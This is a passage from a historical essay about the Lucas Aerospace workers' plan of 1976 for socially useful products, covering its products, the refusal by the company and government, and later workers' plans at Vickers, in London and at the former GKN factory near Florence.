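Cooley says that the Spina Bifida Association of Australia wanted to order 2,000 hobcarts and that Lucas refused to make them, again because they were incompatible with its product range. Young offenders in a borstal, a type of youth prison, had made about 500 by 1981. The minister for disabled people told Parliament in May 1978 that a British family could also get one through the government's artificial limb and appliance centres (Hansard 1978).

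The hobcart is the only one of the five products known to have reached its users in any number. It was the simplest of them and needed no aerospace technology, which also made it a poor way to prevent redundancies. If a borstal workshop could make hobcarts, an order for 2,000 would not have occupied many skilled engineers for long.

### Telechiric machines

The word "telechiric" comes from the Greek for "distant hand". The operator of a telechiric machine moves controls in a safe place, and motors make a mechanical arm elsewhere copy the movement. Cameras show the operator what the arm is doing, and sensors can pass back some of the force the arm meets, so the operator feels when a bolt is tight. In a Commons debate of February 1979, printed in Hansard's *Lucas Aerospace*, the MP Sydney Tierney mentioned mining and underwater work as uses.

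Lucas had relevant expertise in hydraulics, precise actuators (the devices that turn a signal into movement) and control electronics. Thring contributed the insight that the company could use this expertise to build telechiric machines. Stewards at Marston Green had included similar machines in their 1975 mini-plan, but these seem never to have been built. Smith's list of the prototypes that travelled on the road-rail bus includes robotic vision systems but no telechiric machine.

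The combine also liked these machines because they relied on workers' skill. A telechiric coal cutter needs an experienced miner at the controls, out of reach of the dust and falling rock, whereas an automatic one replaces the miner. Cooley and his colleagues took a similar approach to the lathe, a machine that shapes metal as it spins. They broke a turner's skilled work down into 180 elements and looked for a way to build a computer-assisted lathe that left the judgement to the turner.

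### Cooley's case for practical knowledge

Cooley set out the thinking behind this in *Architect or Bee?*, first published in 1980. The title comes from Karl Marx, who wrote that a bee's cells may put an architect to shame, but that even the worst architect imagines the building before putting it up. Cooley thought everyone's work should involve this kind of imagination. Hill explains in a review of the 2015 edition that Cooley blamed the division of labour for giving the planning to one group and the making to another, and for treating the planners' knowledge as superior.

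Much of what makers know is tacit knowledge, which they gain by doing the job and cannot fully write down. Cooley complained that schools and employers mistook being good with words for intelligence, and so overlooked people who showed their intelligence in what they made. The combine therefore told members that they could build a model of a product, or come and talk about it, instead of writing a proposal.

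In his view, the planners lose something too. He described a designer who worked only on a computer and put a decimal point in the wrong place on a drawing of an igniter, a part like a spark plug. Workers on the shop floor made the part ten times too big in every dimension. When they brought it to the designer's desk, he did not notice that it was the wrong size.

Cooley's main example of shop-floor knowledge was an axle for the road-rail vehicle. He and his colleagues asked a skilled worker how thick it should be, instead of calculating the thickness as he would have done for an aircraft part. The worker said 35 millimetres, and they made it to that size and it worked. Cooley believed that asking ordinary workers let them take part in design, when long formulas would have shut them out.

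The story shows that the worker's estimate was good enough, but an axle much thicker than necessary would have passed the same test. Aircraft engineers do long calculations partly because every extra kilogram increases fuel use and reduces payload for the life of the aircraft. Extra weight matters much less on a bus, so it was reasonable to rely on experience for the axle. Experience would have been less reliable for a new part that nobody had made before, or one that might crack after years of use. The igniter story is as much about workers who no longer felt able to question a drawing as about a designer who had lost touch with real objects.

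Cooley's claim that combining the two kinds of knowledge was valuable is stronger than his claim that shop-floor workers in general could contribute in this way. Smith points out that Lucas Aerospace was unusually suitable, because its fitters and machinists already worked with engineers on new products. Workers on a mass-production line had less experience of doing so. King, who admires the plan, also calls the workforce's very high skill a major factor.

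*Architect or Bee?* also makes the larger claim that workers can judge what is worth making. Cooley argued that the people who produce things also live in houses, use buses and fall ill, so they know what society lacks. The combine wrote its questionnaire to make members think about their lives both at work and outside it. Smith records a saying, attributed to a Burnley worker, that people knew a socially useful product when they saw one.

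The hobcart supports part of this claim. Lucas workers cared about a need that their employer had no interest in, and they had the ability to meet it. But they learned of the need by visiting the children, and got the design right by working with medical staff. Parry Evans said he had never before met anyone who would use something he had designed. In aerospace he had learned how to make things but very little about who needed them, and the same was presumably true of most of his colleagues. King notes that at least half of Cooley's criteria for a socially useful product concern how people design and make it and how the work affects them. Workers had direct knowledge of those matters, but a Lucas fitter had no more authority than a nurse or a bus passenger to decide which needs should come first.

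### What the workforce added

The workforce's contribution to several of the famous products was therefore the engineering. The road-rail bus that Fletcher proposed needed people who could make the parts, find an old coach and pay for it. Burnley could build and test the heat pump that Elliott suggested.

Workers also noticed that Lucas was getting rid of its heart pacemaker and kidney dialysis machine. Cooley said that 3,000 people a year died in Britain because they could not get dialysis. The stewards proposed keeping the dialysis machine and improving it with carbon filters and a microprocessor, so that a patient could wear it like a rucksack. This was less original than a road-rail bus, but Lucas would have started with a working product and people who understood it. MayDay Rooms notes that several sites had small amounts of industrial and medical work that the company could have built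 on.

Some ideas appear to have been entirely the workforce's own. Members at one plant designed a light life-support system for ambulances after learning how many heart-attack patients died before reaching intensive care. Most of the workforce's other proposals are now little more than names on a list, so it is impossible to say how good they were.

### Whether the products could have sold

The economist Grahame Thompson objected in 1982 that the list was too long and that nobody had shown the products to be commercially viable. The record mostly supports him. Albury wrote that the combine had researched only twelve of its 150 products in any detail. Tierney, who supported the stewards, was still asking ministers for a feasibility study in February 1979, three years after the launch. He told the Commons that by the workers' own account "one or two" of the products could succeed commercially,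 whereas the stewards had expected about half to make a profit. He may have been giving a minimum that anyone could accept, but neither figure was based on a study of sales.

The length of the list is defensible, because seventeen sites with different machines and skills needed different work, and 150 ideas came to about nine for each. A company looking for new products would also start with many ideas and drop most of them. The combine had good reason not to narrow the list itself, because any idea it cut might have been some factory's best hope. Lucas had the sales staff and accounts needed to choose, but declined to use them for this.

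The retarder brake shows what such a study might have found. It uses magnets to slow a spinning part of the vehicle's drive, so a heavy coach can descend a long hill without overheating its ordinary brakes. The Lucas Plan cited a coach crash in Yorkshire that had killed 32 people in May 1975, and new European rules on braking. It estimated that only 10% of Britain's 75,000 buses and coaches had a retarder. That left more than 67,000 possible sales, a better market case than most of the products had. But about 7,500 vehicles already had one, so Lucas would have faced established suppliers, and coach owners had mostly chosen not to pay for one.

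Supporters of the plan also disputed what "viable" should mean. Scarbrow, the combine's secretary, said that the state paid £40 a week to keep a redundant Lucas worker idle, or about £70 including administration. Cooley calculated that benefits and lost taxes roughly equalled the average industrial wage. If so, the government could pay people to make kidney machines at almost no extra cost. The argument was strong where redundant workers would otherwise have stayed unemployed long-term. But it left out the cost of materials, tooling and factory space, and the Treasury would have received the savings while Lucas carried the risk. The argument therefore supported public subsidy or public orders, but gave Lucas no reason to act without them.

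The consultants' forecast of £1,000 million was for the whole European market. Lucas would have had to win a share of it from other manufacturers and then make a profit. Customers would also have had to accept an engine in or beside the house, with its noise and servicing. The world oil price collapsed in 1986, the year for which Cooley quoted the forecast, and cheap fuel weakened the case for buying any expensive fuel-saving device.

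Heat pumps and hybrid cars eventually sold in very large numbers, so the people who put them in the plan had seen something important. But nearly all the heat pumps that households bought were electric. The first mass-produced hybrid car, the Toyota Prius, went on sale in 1997, 21 years after the plan. Even Lucas, which had started early on electric vehicles and had far more money than the stewards, still had only a prototype hybrid car in 1983.

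## How the plan was pressed and refused, 1976 to 1981

### The company's reply

Lucas Aerospace answered the plan on 24 April 1976, three months after its launch. Management wrote that it would stay with its traditional aerospace and defence business, since a company in a market economy could secure jobs only by making what it made best. It also disputed the stewards' idea of social usefulness, arguing that people needed civil aircraft for business and pleasure and that the country needed military aircraft for its defence. It was willing to consider products outside aerospace only if they required a similar level of technology.

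Management added that recent defence cuts had not affected the company "to any great extent", and McLoughlin thinks it had a point. The government planned to cut about 10,000 aerospace jobs, 4% of the total, gradually between 1975 and 1980. In its annual report for 1975, Lucas forecast some £200 million of military orders over the following decade. The directors therefore had a business reason for refusing the plan, regardless of who wrote it.

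Management's reply did most damage by restricting discussion of the stewards' ideas to the "local consultative machinery", the regular meetings between managers and elected representatives at each site. Management sent the reply to officials of the separate unions but not to the combine. Scarbrow objected that management always preferred to deal with union proposals "on a site by site, piecemeal basis". The combine's proposed products had to be made across several sites, so no single site could agree to them. *The Engineer* complained that the company had "scuttled potentially profitable ideas as well as a peaceful future". Lucas denied having rejected the whole plan and pointed to its offer of local talks.

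Some stewards wanted to hold out for a national agreement, but those at Burnley took up the offer. Several local managers came to the teach-in there in July 1976, and Elliott says they hinted in private that new products were long overdue. One told Swedish radio that he hoped the central management would accept the plan once it saw how enthusiastic the employees were. In September the Burnley managers agreed to a heat-pump development programme, and in January 1977 they agreed to two gas-powered prototypes, which engineers later tested in council houses in Milton Keynes. Elliott called this a major breakthrough, but no other site is known to have got as far.

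The technical union TASS, which had about 4,000 members across Lucas Industries and which the company did recognise, put parts of the plan into its annual pay claim in June 1976. Its negotiators argued that recent pay settlements had amounted to wage cuts, so the company should spend the money it had saved on socially useful products, starting with a 40% increase in kidney-machine production. *UNEASY PEACE AT LUCAS* (Phillips, 1976), published in a management journal, reported that the company's handling of the plan could imperil the pay talks. Elliott does not report that TASS won any of its product demands.

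### Sent back to the unions

In the autumn of 1976 Scarbrow asked the company for materials and staff time to continue the research. Alan Witney, a personnel manager, told him to use the unions' resources. In December Witney wrote that Lucas would not make any arrangement that might prejudice its existing procedures with the staff and manual unions. Scarbrow called this a complete change of policy. He was largely right, because the company had previously been willing to meet the combine.

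The combine had meanwhile appealed to the government. Benn had moved to another department in 1975, and the new industry secretary, Eric Varley, left the stewards' letters to his junior ministers. Kaufman replied that the stewards should go through "the accepted trade union machinery". Les Huckfield, the other minister who dealt with them, wrote that the company and its employees should consider the plan between themselves. Ministers kept to this position for two years. Hansard (1978) records that in May 1978 an MP asked whether the department had raised the combine's proposals for saving work at Hemel Hempstead, and that Huckfield again referred the matter to management and the recognised unions.

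The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of British unions, was more helpful at first. David Lea, who ran its economic department, shared the combine's concern that the company would not meet it. He advised the stewards to try again and to point out that workers had a responsibility for planning their company's future. They sent his letter to management, which replied with Witney's refusal. Early in 1977 Ray Edwards, an official of one of the unions at Lucas, complained that the TUC had "cut across the official trade union movement within Lucas". Lea apologised and withdrew his encouragement. McLoughlin found no sign in the archives that the TUC took any further part.

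The stewards could now turn only to the Confederation, which insisted on controlling all contact between engineering trade unionists and ministers. In June 1977 Kaufman said he understood that it would respond positively to the combine. By October Scarbrow was complaining that it had not answered his letter. "It might be just a matter of routine for you," he wrote, but his members' jobs were at stake. In April 1978 the combine applied for official recognition, and the Confederation's leaders replied that there was "no provision in the constitution for the recognition of combine committees". This left the stewards without an official channel, because the company would deal only with recognised unions, ministers deferred to the Confederation, and the Confederation would not recognise a committee that cut across its member unions.

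Kaufman defended his part in this in the Commons in May 1978 (Hansard, 1978). He said he had to work with the Confederation every day and that it would "very much resent" it if he bypassed its normal machinery. The constraint was real, because Labour depended on the unions for money and votes, but it also suited Kaufman by sparing him an argument with the company. Still, when a Conservative MP joked about workers who wanted to build "supersonic caravans", Kaufman answered that the stewards' proposals were very constructive.

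TASS, Cooley's union, was divided about the plan. Its general secretary, Ken Gill, told officials in a 1978 circular that the plan was not union policy, because the engineering union's national conference had failed to support it. Yet the TASS executive had also raised the plan with the Confederation. Albury says Gill went further and told the union not to spend time or resources on the plan. *Obituary*, a tribute by Parkin, a former activist in the union, suggests a political motive. Cooley had left the Communist Party to help found a small Maoist rival, which put him at odds with the Communists, who had long wanted to control the union. This may explain some of the coolness in TASS, but it cannot explain why officials of the other unions were equally wary of a committee they did not control.

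### Huckfield's case against conversion

Huckfield set out the most detailed objections in May 1977, in a paper for a Labour Party study group on defence spending. He praised the combine for looking for new ways to use its members' skills. He argued that a large move from military to civil production would take about five years if it were to use the workforce properly.

Jobs, he wrote, depended first on demand. A converted factory needed a market, existing or new, and the company would have to win it. Breaking into a market or greatly expanding one took years of often heavy investment. Companies would face a high commercial risk and might ask the government for large-scale support. Success could also take work from firms that already supplied those markets, and he wrote that the new jobs "must not be at the expense of other workers' jobs" there.

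Huckfield also argued that defence work was valuable. Civil aircraft and shipbuilding were severely depressed, which made military orders more important in the short term. Arms factories were major employers in some regions, and military research helped keep the civil aerospace business viable. Defence exports were worth some £850 million a year, and he thought foreign customers would keep buying only if Britain's own forces showed confidence in the equipment by buying it too. He added that the unions in the defence industries often gave ministers the same warning about how long conversion would take.

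His best point was about displaced jobs, and the stewards had no general answer to it. A retarder brake from Lucas would have taken sales from other brake makers. The objection was weaker for kidney machines, because patients were dying for lack of them and a new producer could have increased the supply without putting anyone out of work.

His timescale was a reason to start early. The combine wanted a gradual change, and five years from the plan's launch would have ended in January 1981. The export figure was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because it covered far more than Lucas Aerospace, whose total sales were about £90 million in 1975–76. Arms exports were not a secure source of work either. By February 1979 a British contract with Iran worth about £2 billion was coming to a halt, as the Labour MP Bob Cryer pointed out in the Commons.

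### Industrial action and publicity

In February 1977 the company made the redundancy threat that the combine had been waiting for, announcing that lost orders had left it with about 1,100 too many workers. (Elliott's figures for the three places affected, 500 at Liverpool and 350 each at Birmingham and Burnley, add up to 1,200.) The workforce immediately banned overtime, refused to move selected parts, and warned that strikes would follow any sackings.

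The combine's strongest means of pressure was disrupting production. The factories depended on one another for components, so a few people could do this without a general strike. The stewards also used the plan to involve Parliament. On 1 March, more than 70 representatives of the Lucas workers met about a dozen MPs and junior ministers in the Commons. Later that month, 11 Labour MPs questioned two senior managers there. According to one of the MPs, Audrey Wise, the managers said they were anxious to diversify and did not need the combine to tell them to, but became "extremely vague" when asked about products.

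By November 1977 Lucas had made nobody redundant. But the combine's own newspaper reported that the company was encouraging a breakaway committee of manual workers from five sites and letting it meet on company premises. Albury also mentions a rival committee. Such a split would have weakened the combine, which had been effective because it united office and factory staff.

The plan attracted publicity easily. The stewards spoke at conferences in Europe and America, and the Open University made a documentary about them in 1978. *Industrial Management* returned to the subject in an editorial, *Lucas workers deserve better than this* (1978), after television had devoted two hours to the plan. Cryer said managers had refused for three years to discuss the plan with the stewards, and had finally done so only in a television studio.

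The peace movement was the combine's most enthusiastic ally. Opponents had always answered its general argument against arms by saying that disarmament would destroy jobs, and the stewards gave it a reply from inside the industry. Cooley addressed the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's annual conference in November 1978, and the conference resolved to promote other jobs for arms workers. Supporters nominated the combine for the Nobel Peace Prize in 1979. Huckfield, who sat on Labour's national executive, told the Commons that he had backed the nomination, although his department had declined for more than two years to take up the plan with the company.

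None of this could hurt Lucas Aerospace commercially, because the company sold to aircraft makers and governments and the plan's admirers had nothing to boycott. Publicity could embarrass ministers, however, and it worked best when the company wanted public money.

### The closures of 1978

Early in 1978, almost exactly two years after the launch, Lucas announced that it would close its factories in Liverpool, Bradford and Coventry. In June it said that it would build new ones at Huyton, near Liverpool, and at Bradford, which would provide at least 500 and 400 jobs. The government was to pay much of the cost:

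| Public support | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grant towards interest payments, Liverpool project | £2.2 million |
| Regional development grants, Liverpool project | £890,000 (estimate) |
| Factory at Huyton, rent-free for five years | up to £3 million |
| Factory at Bradford, rent-free for two years | up to £2 million |

The total was about £8 million. Huckfield, who gave these figures to Parliament, admitted that the projects would still leave Lucas with fewer jobs than before. When Cryer asked why the department had not consulted the combine, Huckfield replied that such discussions were normally confidential. He had warned a year earlier that converting arms factories might require large-scale public support. The government was now giving such support to a company that was closing factories, without asking it to change what it made.

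The stewards suspected collusion. The MP for Huyton was Harold Wilson, the former prime minister, and Sir Antony Part had joined the Lucas board after retiring as the most senior civil servant at the Department of Industry. Part said he had followed the official procedure and the advisory committee had approved his appointment. Neither connection proves that anyone did Lucas a favour, but both help to explain why the stewards no longer believed the department was neutral. The Confederation, however, welcomed the Huyton factory and had "no doubt" that its own representations had influenced the decision.

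The closures did improve the combine's access. In July 1978 Kaufman told MPs that the combine had taken part in official talks with management for the first time, after he had spoken to Gill (Hansard, 1978). The Labour MP Jeff Rooker credited Roy Grantham, who had just taken over as the Confederation's lead negotiator. The Confederation set up a working party, which included combine members, to examine the threatened sites. In August the prime minister, James Callaghan, wrote that his ministers had been "wholly constructive" and that it was now best to wait.

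The working party's interim report suggested eight products for the threatened factories, but most of what Wise told MPs about it concerned the existing business. The company said modernising the Coventry foundry would cost £500,000, while the working party estimated £200,000. The working party also found that most of the technical staff who designed castings for Lucas did not know what the company's own foundry could do, and complained that managers at some sites had instructions to withhold information. Wise was a committed supporter, and the Commons debate does not include the company's answer to these claims. Still, criticisms based on workers' knowledge of their own factories were harder to dismiss than a forecast for a product that nobody had yet sold.

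### The agreement of February 1979

On 12 February 1979 Cryer, Wise and two other Labour MPs put the combine's case in a late Commons debate. They wanted ministers to start work on the plan itself at a meeting of the government, the unions and the company two days later. Huckfield said this was difficult because one level of the unions was telling his department to pursue the plan, while another, often with elected leaders, was telling it not to. He also said that government departments were already working on many of the same technologies, and that new airliners from Boeing, Airbus and British Aerospace had changed the outlook for equipment makers. He argued that Lucas had to win business on these airliners quickly or its long-term prospects would be bleak.

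Kaufman chaired the meeting on 14 February, and combine members attended as part of the union side. Hansard (1979) prints the agreement in full. Lucas would close the old Liverpool and Bradford factories on its own timetable. In return, the Huyton factory would employ 800 people instead of 500. There would be no compulsory redundancies at Liverpool for two years, and none at Bradford as a result of the reorganisation.

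The agreement also set up a group to study "a limited number of alternative products", some chosen by the Confederation and some by management. Lucas would supply the chairman, the financial and marketing staff and an independent consultant. The Confederation would nominate two shop stewards. If the group found commercially viable products, the company would use its "best endeavours" to make them on Merseyside.

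For the first time, Lucas had agreed in writing to consider products that its workers proposed, but it had given up very little control. The agreement did not mention the combine, set no deadline for the group and did not commit the company to any investment. Social need was not among the tests for a product. Its firm commitments were all about jobs and factories, which the unions and the company already knew how to bargain over.

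### After the change of government

Labour lost the general election in May 1979. The new Conservative government had no interest in planning agreements or arms conversion, so Lucas no longer had to fear awkward questions from ministers about its product group. The stewards recalled that three years of Confederation procedure and departmental red tape had left them unable to resist a new offensive.

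The stewards still had some power on the shop floor. According to King, in 1980 and 1981 the combine forced the company to stop introducing new machinery at all its plants for a year, while it consulted workers about how to deal with the technology. He adds that workers fed nonsense data into the company's computers. King gives no source for either claim and admires the stewards, so the moratorium may have been less complete than he suggests. If he is broadly right, the combine could still block a change it disliked, even though it had no hope of getting its own products made.

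Lucas dismissed Cooley in 1981. *Mike Cooley obituary* (Palmer, 2020) says the company fired him for his activism. Palmer later worked with Cooley and was writing a tribute, but *This Day in Labor History*, on the American blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, gives much the same explanation. Neither reports the company's stated reason. Cooley soon found a senior post with the Greater London Enterprise Board, a public body that supported new businesses. Most of his colleagues could not have expected such an offer. The dismissal also removed the plan's best-known advocate from the workforce he had spoken for.

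### Did the plan save jobs?

According to King, the surviving stewards accept that Lucas never carried out the plan, but say it raised morale and won so much public support that the combine could defeat repeated attempts to cut jobs and close plants.

The best evidence for this comes from the early years, when the company backed down at Hemel Hempstead in 1975 and held off on threatened redundancies in 1977. But industrial action or the threat of it played a large part both times, and the first victory came before the plan was public. The second may only have delayed job losses, since the company announced the three closures a few months later.

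The Liverpool closure is the hardest case for the stewards. Albury writes that Lucas proposed 2,000 redundancies on Merseyside in late 1978 and that 1,500 of the jobs went. He says government investment, not new products, saved the other 500. His figure of 500 matches the original size of the Huyton factory. If Lucas kept its promise to employ 800 there, the loss was nearer 1,200. Those 300 extra jobs and the two years of protection from compulsory redundancy are the clearest gains from the campaign, although the Confederation's bargaining also helped win them.

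The total workforce did shrink more slowly once the stewards began their campaign. The earlier cuts had averaged about 1,250 jobs a year. Between 1974 and 1979 the loss was 300 to 400 a year, leaving 11,000 to 11,500 workers. The combine may have helped, but the shock of the Rolls-Royce collapse had also passed, and by 1978 airlines were ordering new aircraft. The stewards can fairly claim to have delayed some cuts and softened others, but their claim to have defeated attempts to close plants does not fit what happened in Liverpool.

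### Explanations of the defeat

Many combine members believed, like Cooley, that the directors would rather give up a profitable product than let workers help choose it. Norman Tebbit, a Conservative MP, raised the obvious objection in May 1978, when he asked Kaufman whether he really thought the directors were "perversely or malevolently" throwing away good business, or whether the ideas were simply bad. Thompson's later criticism that the products were commercially unproven gave some support to Tebbit's objection.

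The company's conduct supports the stewards more than Tebbit acknowledged. Lucas worked on electric vehicles, hybrids and a heat pump, so its objection was to bargaining over such products rather than to making them. It let Burnley develop the heat pump under local managers, and it agreed to study other products once it could provide the chairman. But military orders and new airliners also offered a safer return than most of the plan's proposals. The directors therefore had both a commercial reason to refuse the plan and a wish to keep control, and the record does not show which mattered more to them.

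The Confederation had no power to make Lucas build anything, so McLoughlin overstates its role by calling it the ultimate obstacle. When it did take up the stewards' case, in 1978 and 1979, the stewards got more jobs at Huyton and a study group. The Confederation mainly delayed the combine, which spent most of three years trying to get into official talks. These were the last years in which ministers had any political reason to listen.

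His broader explanation is that the state wanted to protect the defence industry, and Huckfield's paper is good evidence that ministers thought in these terms. The state could have applied pressure. Huckfield told the Commons that Rolls-Royce took about 45% of Lucas Aerospace's production and that the Ministry of Defence bought about half that amount directly. Rolls-Royce had been publicly owned since its collapse, so roughly two-thirds of Lucas Aerospace's output went to the state or to a firm it owned. In June 1977 the Transport and General Workers' Union urged ministers to use their power as a buyer to insist on planning agreements with defence firms, but ministers never did so with Lucas.

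Defence was probably not the only reason. By July 1978 the government had reached only one planning agreement with a private company in four years, which suggests it was reluctant to press private firms of any kind. The plan left Lucas in aerospace, so ministers had little to fear from it on military grounds, but adopting it would have meant a quarrel with both the company and the Confederation.

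Smith puts more weight on the political turn after 1979, when the Thatcher government and its belief in free markets swept aside the movement for socially useful production. This explains the fate of the wider movement well, but it works less well for Lucas, because the company had refused the plan three years before the election and Labour ministers had let that refusal stand. Smith himself notes that the stewards' leaders suspected from the start that the plan alone would persuade neither management nor government. That was partly why they campaigned for a general right to socially useful work.

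Albury argued in 1979 that the whole strategy was mistaken, because only a socialist society could choose its products democratically and detailed plans drew workers away from ordinary struggles over pay, safety and jobs. His evidence for this diversion is thin. He shows that wages at Lucas were about average and that the combine no longer led on health and safety, but he admits that many other stewards' committees had declined in the same way. Parkin, then a young union representative and a member of the Socialist Workers Party, recalls that his party organiser took a similar view, dismissing the plan as "utopian" and strongly discouraging him from taking part. Such opposition deprived the combine of potential help from activists experienced in organising strikes.

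Albury's argument about power was stronger. He argued that a workforce too weak to win a wage claim was unlikely to win control over production, because it would have to use the same tactics for both. The Lucas workers were strong enough in 1977 to make redundancies costly for the company. But an overtime ban could only interrupt the work Lucas already had. To get a new product made, they needed the company to invest for several years, and they could not have kept up industrial action for that long.

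## Later workers' plans, 1977 to 2026

Other groups of workers took up the idea while the Lucas campaign was still running. Scarbrow wrote in November 1977, in a statement at the front of Elliott's pamphlet, that they were already extending it. Smith (2026), in *Looking forwards to the Lucas Plan*, reports that workers were drawing up their own plans at the arms maker Vickers, the British Aircraft Corporation, the tyre maker Dunlop, the turbine maker Parsons and the car maker Chrysler. None of these companies is known to have changed its main products as a result. Later groups got somewhat further with money from a city council or by setting up their own firm.

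### Vickers

The Vickers works at Elswick, in Newcastle upon Tyne, built tanks. Jim Murray, who chaired its shop stewards' committee for more than twenty years, had much in common with the leaders of the Lucas combine. According to BFI's *Works Convenor*, an introduction to a film about him, he helped set up combine committees because separate unions were dividing the workforce. Between 1973 and 1975 he and other Tyneside stewards also helped the Labour Party develop its industrial policies.

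The stewards wanted Vickers to make socially useful products instead of tanks, according to NELH's *Jim Murray 1929*. Their case first appeared in a 14-page pamphlet, *Building a Chieftain Tank and the alternative* (1978). A longer-term assessment, *A farewell to arms?*, followed in 1980. Outsiders seem to have written it, since its title page describes it as "prepared for" the stewards' committee. According to *Report by Martin Levy*, Wainwright led an attempt to develop a plan for the Vickers tank factory. Researchers therefore probably did more of the writing than they had at Lucas.

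The government was the obvious source of money, because it already bought the tanks. But when redundancies threatened Elswick, Margaret Thatcher wrote to Newcastle's council about the hope of another tank order. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Defence* lists the letter among the Downing Street papers.

Vickers closed Elswick in September 1982 and moved tank production to a new factory at nearby Scotswood. According to notes on the Murray film published by Yfanefa, the new factory needed far fewer people, and Murray lost his job along with hundreds of others. Vickers was willing to pay for a new factory, but only to make a product it already knew how to sell.

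Murray kept asking Vickers to make something other than tanks, without any known success. Bulldozers cleared the old works in the summer of 1984. The council had promised an industrial and science park on the site, but later chose a hypermarket.

Levy also mentions *Oceans of Work*, a stewards' plan to convert the shipyard at Barrow, in north-west England, from arms production to civilian work. It also failed, and the yard still builds the Royal Navy's nuclear submarines.

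### London's Technology Networks

In 1981, when one in eight workers was unemployed, Londoners elected a left-wing Labour majority to the Greater London Council. The council set up the enterprise board that Cooley joined after Lucas dismissed him. One of the board's first acts was to create the Technology Networks, a group of community workshops that Smith describes in *Technology Networks for Socially Useful Production*. The council could raise money through a local property tax and used its pension funds to support lending, so it did not have to persuade an employer.

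Anyone with an idea for a socially useful product could go to a workshop, use its machine tools and get technical advice. The board wanted to combine local people's skills with the scientific knowledge of London's polytechnics. Representatives of trade unions, community groups and colleges oversaw the workshops. Once a prototype existed, its design went into a "product bank" that other people in the community could use freely. The board also had programmes to help people set up co-operatives to make the products.

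The workshops produced electric bicycles, small wind turbines, devices for disabled people and children's play equipment. Participants also set up energy-saving services, community computer networks and a women's computing co-operative. No other workers' plan of the period has as long a list of working results, but there is no reliable total for the jobs that resulted.

Smith finds that there was too little investment, especially public investment, to turn the prototypes into significant businesses. Some participants wanted to use the workshops to design products, while others wanted to use them to organise people politically. Professional engineers and local people also did not always value the same kind of knowledge, which was the problem Cooley's theory of practical skill was meant to solve.

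The choice of products reflected the shortage of money. The Lucas combine had not wanted to make small windmills or solar collectors for individual homes because, Elliott explains, companies were already selling these to people rich enough to experiment with "self-sufficiency". It preferred medium-sized systems for whole housing estates, and looked for local authorities to work with. London had such an authority a few years later, but a community workshop could build a small wind turbine far more easily than it could heat an estate.

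Thatcher's government abolished the council in 1986, less than five years after the election, and the Networks lost their sponsor. This made it much harder for them to grow, but Smith's account suggests they were already short of capital. Left-wing councils in other cities had opened similar workshops. Smith writes in his longer history that a few projects outlasted the movement, though in a less radical form.

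### The former GKN factory near Florence

On 9 July 2021 more than 400 workers at GKN Driveline, a car-axle factory in Campi Bisenzio, near Florence, learned by email that they had lost their jobs. The factory then belonged to Melrose Industries, a British investment company. The workers occupied the factory within hours. Their organisation, the Factory Collective, resembled the Lucas combine in some ways. *Relazioni industriali o transizione giusta?* (Pellizzoni and Bastos, 2026) describes the collective as a form of self-organisation outside traditional industrial relations.

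The workers wrote their first plan with the help of sympathetic researchers. They proposed to make components for public transport and called on the state to nationalise the factory under workers' control. As Feltrin (2026) explains in *The factory occupation constructing new futures*, Giorgia Meloni's right-wing government was never likely to agree, so the workers turned to the centre-left government of Tuscany.

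The collective drafted a regional law on industrial consortia, which would allow a public body to take over the site. Tuscany passed it in December 2024, and a publicly owned consortium was set up in July 2025 but never began to function. Feltrin blames endless bureaucratic delays and a lack of will in the Democratic Party, which he thinks feared that other workers would copy the example. He supports the collective, so his account of the party's motives needs some caution. The Florence workers got a law passed, which the Lucas stewards never did, but it did not give them a factory.

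The delays also cost the workers more than they cost the region. Many were living on unemployment benefit, and their entitlement was running down.

#### The cooperative's plan

The workers had meanwhile formed a cooperative, GFF ("GKN For Future"). In its business plan, GFF (2024) listed five lines of work: making solar panels, installing them, recycling electrical waste, building cargo bikes and managing the industrial consortium. Former GKN workers were in charge of production and sales for each line. As a cooperative, GFF had to do its own selling, which the Lucas combine had left to the company.

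In January 2026 the collective relaunched its campaign to raise money from supporters, as Feltrin reported in *Ex GKN Florence* (2026). By July about 2,000 people had put in some €1.15 million. L'Indipendente's *Ex GKN* (2026) gives the main figures in the plan that the cooperative announced that month:

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Total investment | €3.7 million, including €1.8 million in loans |
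| Jobs | 24 in the first year, 47 by the fifth |
| Revenue | €2.9 million in the first year, €6.1 million in 2030 |
| First profit | 2028 |

The planned investment is about €79,000 for each of the 47 jobs. If everything goes well, the cooperative will employ fewer than one person for every eight whom GKN dismissed. First-year revenue would be about €120,000 per worker, which is ambitious for a new firm.

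The workers originally wanted to make solar panels in the old factory, with cargo bikes as a sideline. They had neither the building nor enough money, so they decided to start with the bikes in rented premises and add the panel line later. They would also install and recycle solar panels, and Banca Etica, an Italian ethical bank, said it was willing to lend for this. The cooperative planned to start in September 2026, but by early December there was no public confirmation that it had.

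#### The end of the occupation

The factory now belongs to QF, a company in liquidation. In July 2026 QF stated that it could complete a settlement with its creditors only if it got the building back. The settlement depended on an investment of up to €22 million, according to the statement published in Nove da Firenze's *QF* (2026). The money was meant for the creditors, who included the former workers. QF promised to pay the workers in full for wages, severance and unused holiday up to 31 March 2025, when their employment ended. It also promised to bring industry back to the site, but did not name a product.

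QF had tried and failed to recover the building through the courts. In August the workers decided to leave in return for their unpaid wages, as Braun reported in *Besetzte GKN-Fabrik bei Florenz* (2026). By mid-October they had gone and there was a padlocked chain on the gate, according to Zazoom's *Gkn finita l'occupazione Una catena al cancello Blindato il concordato* (2026), a summary of a local newspaper report. Their occupation had lasted more than five years, and Feltrin calls it the longest workplace occupation in Italian history.

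A new local plan gives the workers some protection against property developers. It reserves the land for industry and declares it of public utility, according to Zazoom's *Ex Gkn l’area di Campi Bisenzio ora è di pubblica utilità* (2026). But the plan does not give the cooperative any right to use the land.

Payment of the unpaid wages is less certain. On 27 October lawyers for about sixty former workers agreed to accept two months' pay to end a dispute over their dismissal. The workers will receive it only if the court approves QF's settlement with its creditors (Zazoom, *Ex Gkn svolta giudiziaria Agli operai due mesi di arretrati*, 2026). The court had already postponed the hearing to 25 November (Zazoom, *Ex Gkn rinvio a novembre Il concordato slitta ancora*, 2026). In early December there was still no public report of a decision.

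### What the partial successes had in common

| Case | Who wrote the plan | Possible funders or buyers | What people made | Jobs in the new work | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas Aerospace, 1976 | Stewards and members, with some outside advice | Lucas, government, public services | Prototypes | None known at Lucas | Company refused the plan |
| Vickers Elswick, about 1978–80 | Stewards and outside researchers | Vickers, government | Nothing known | None known | Works closed in 1982 |
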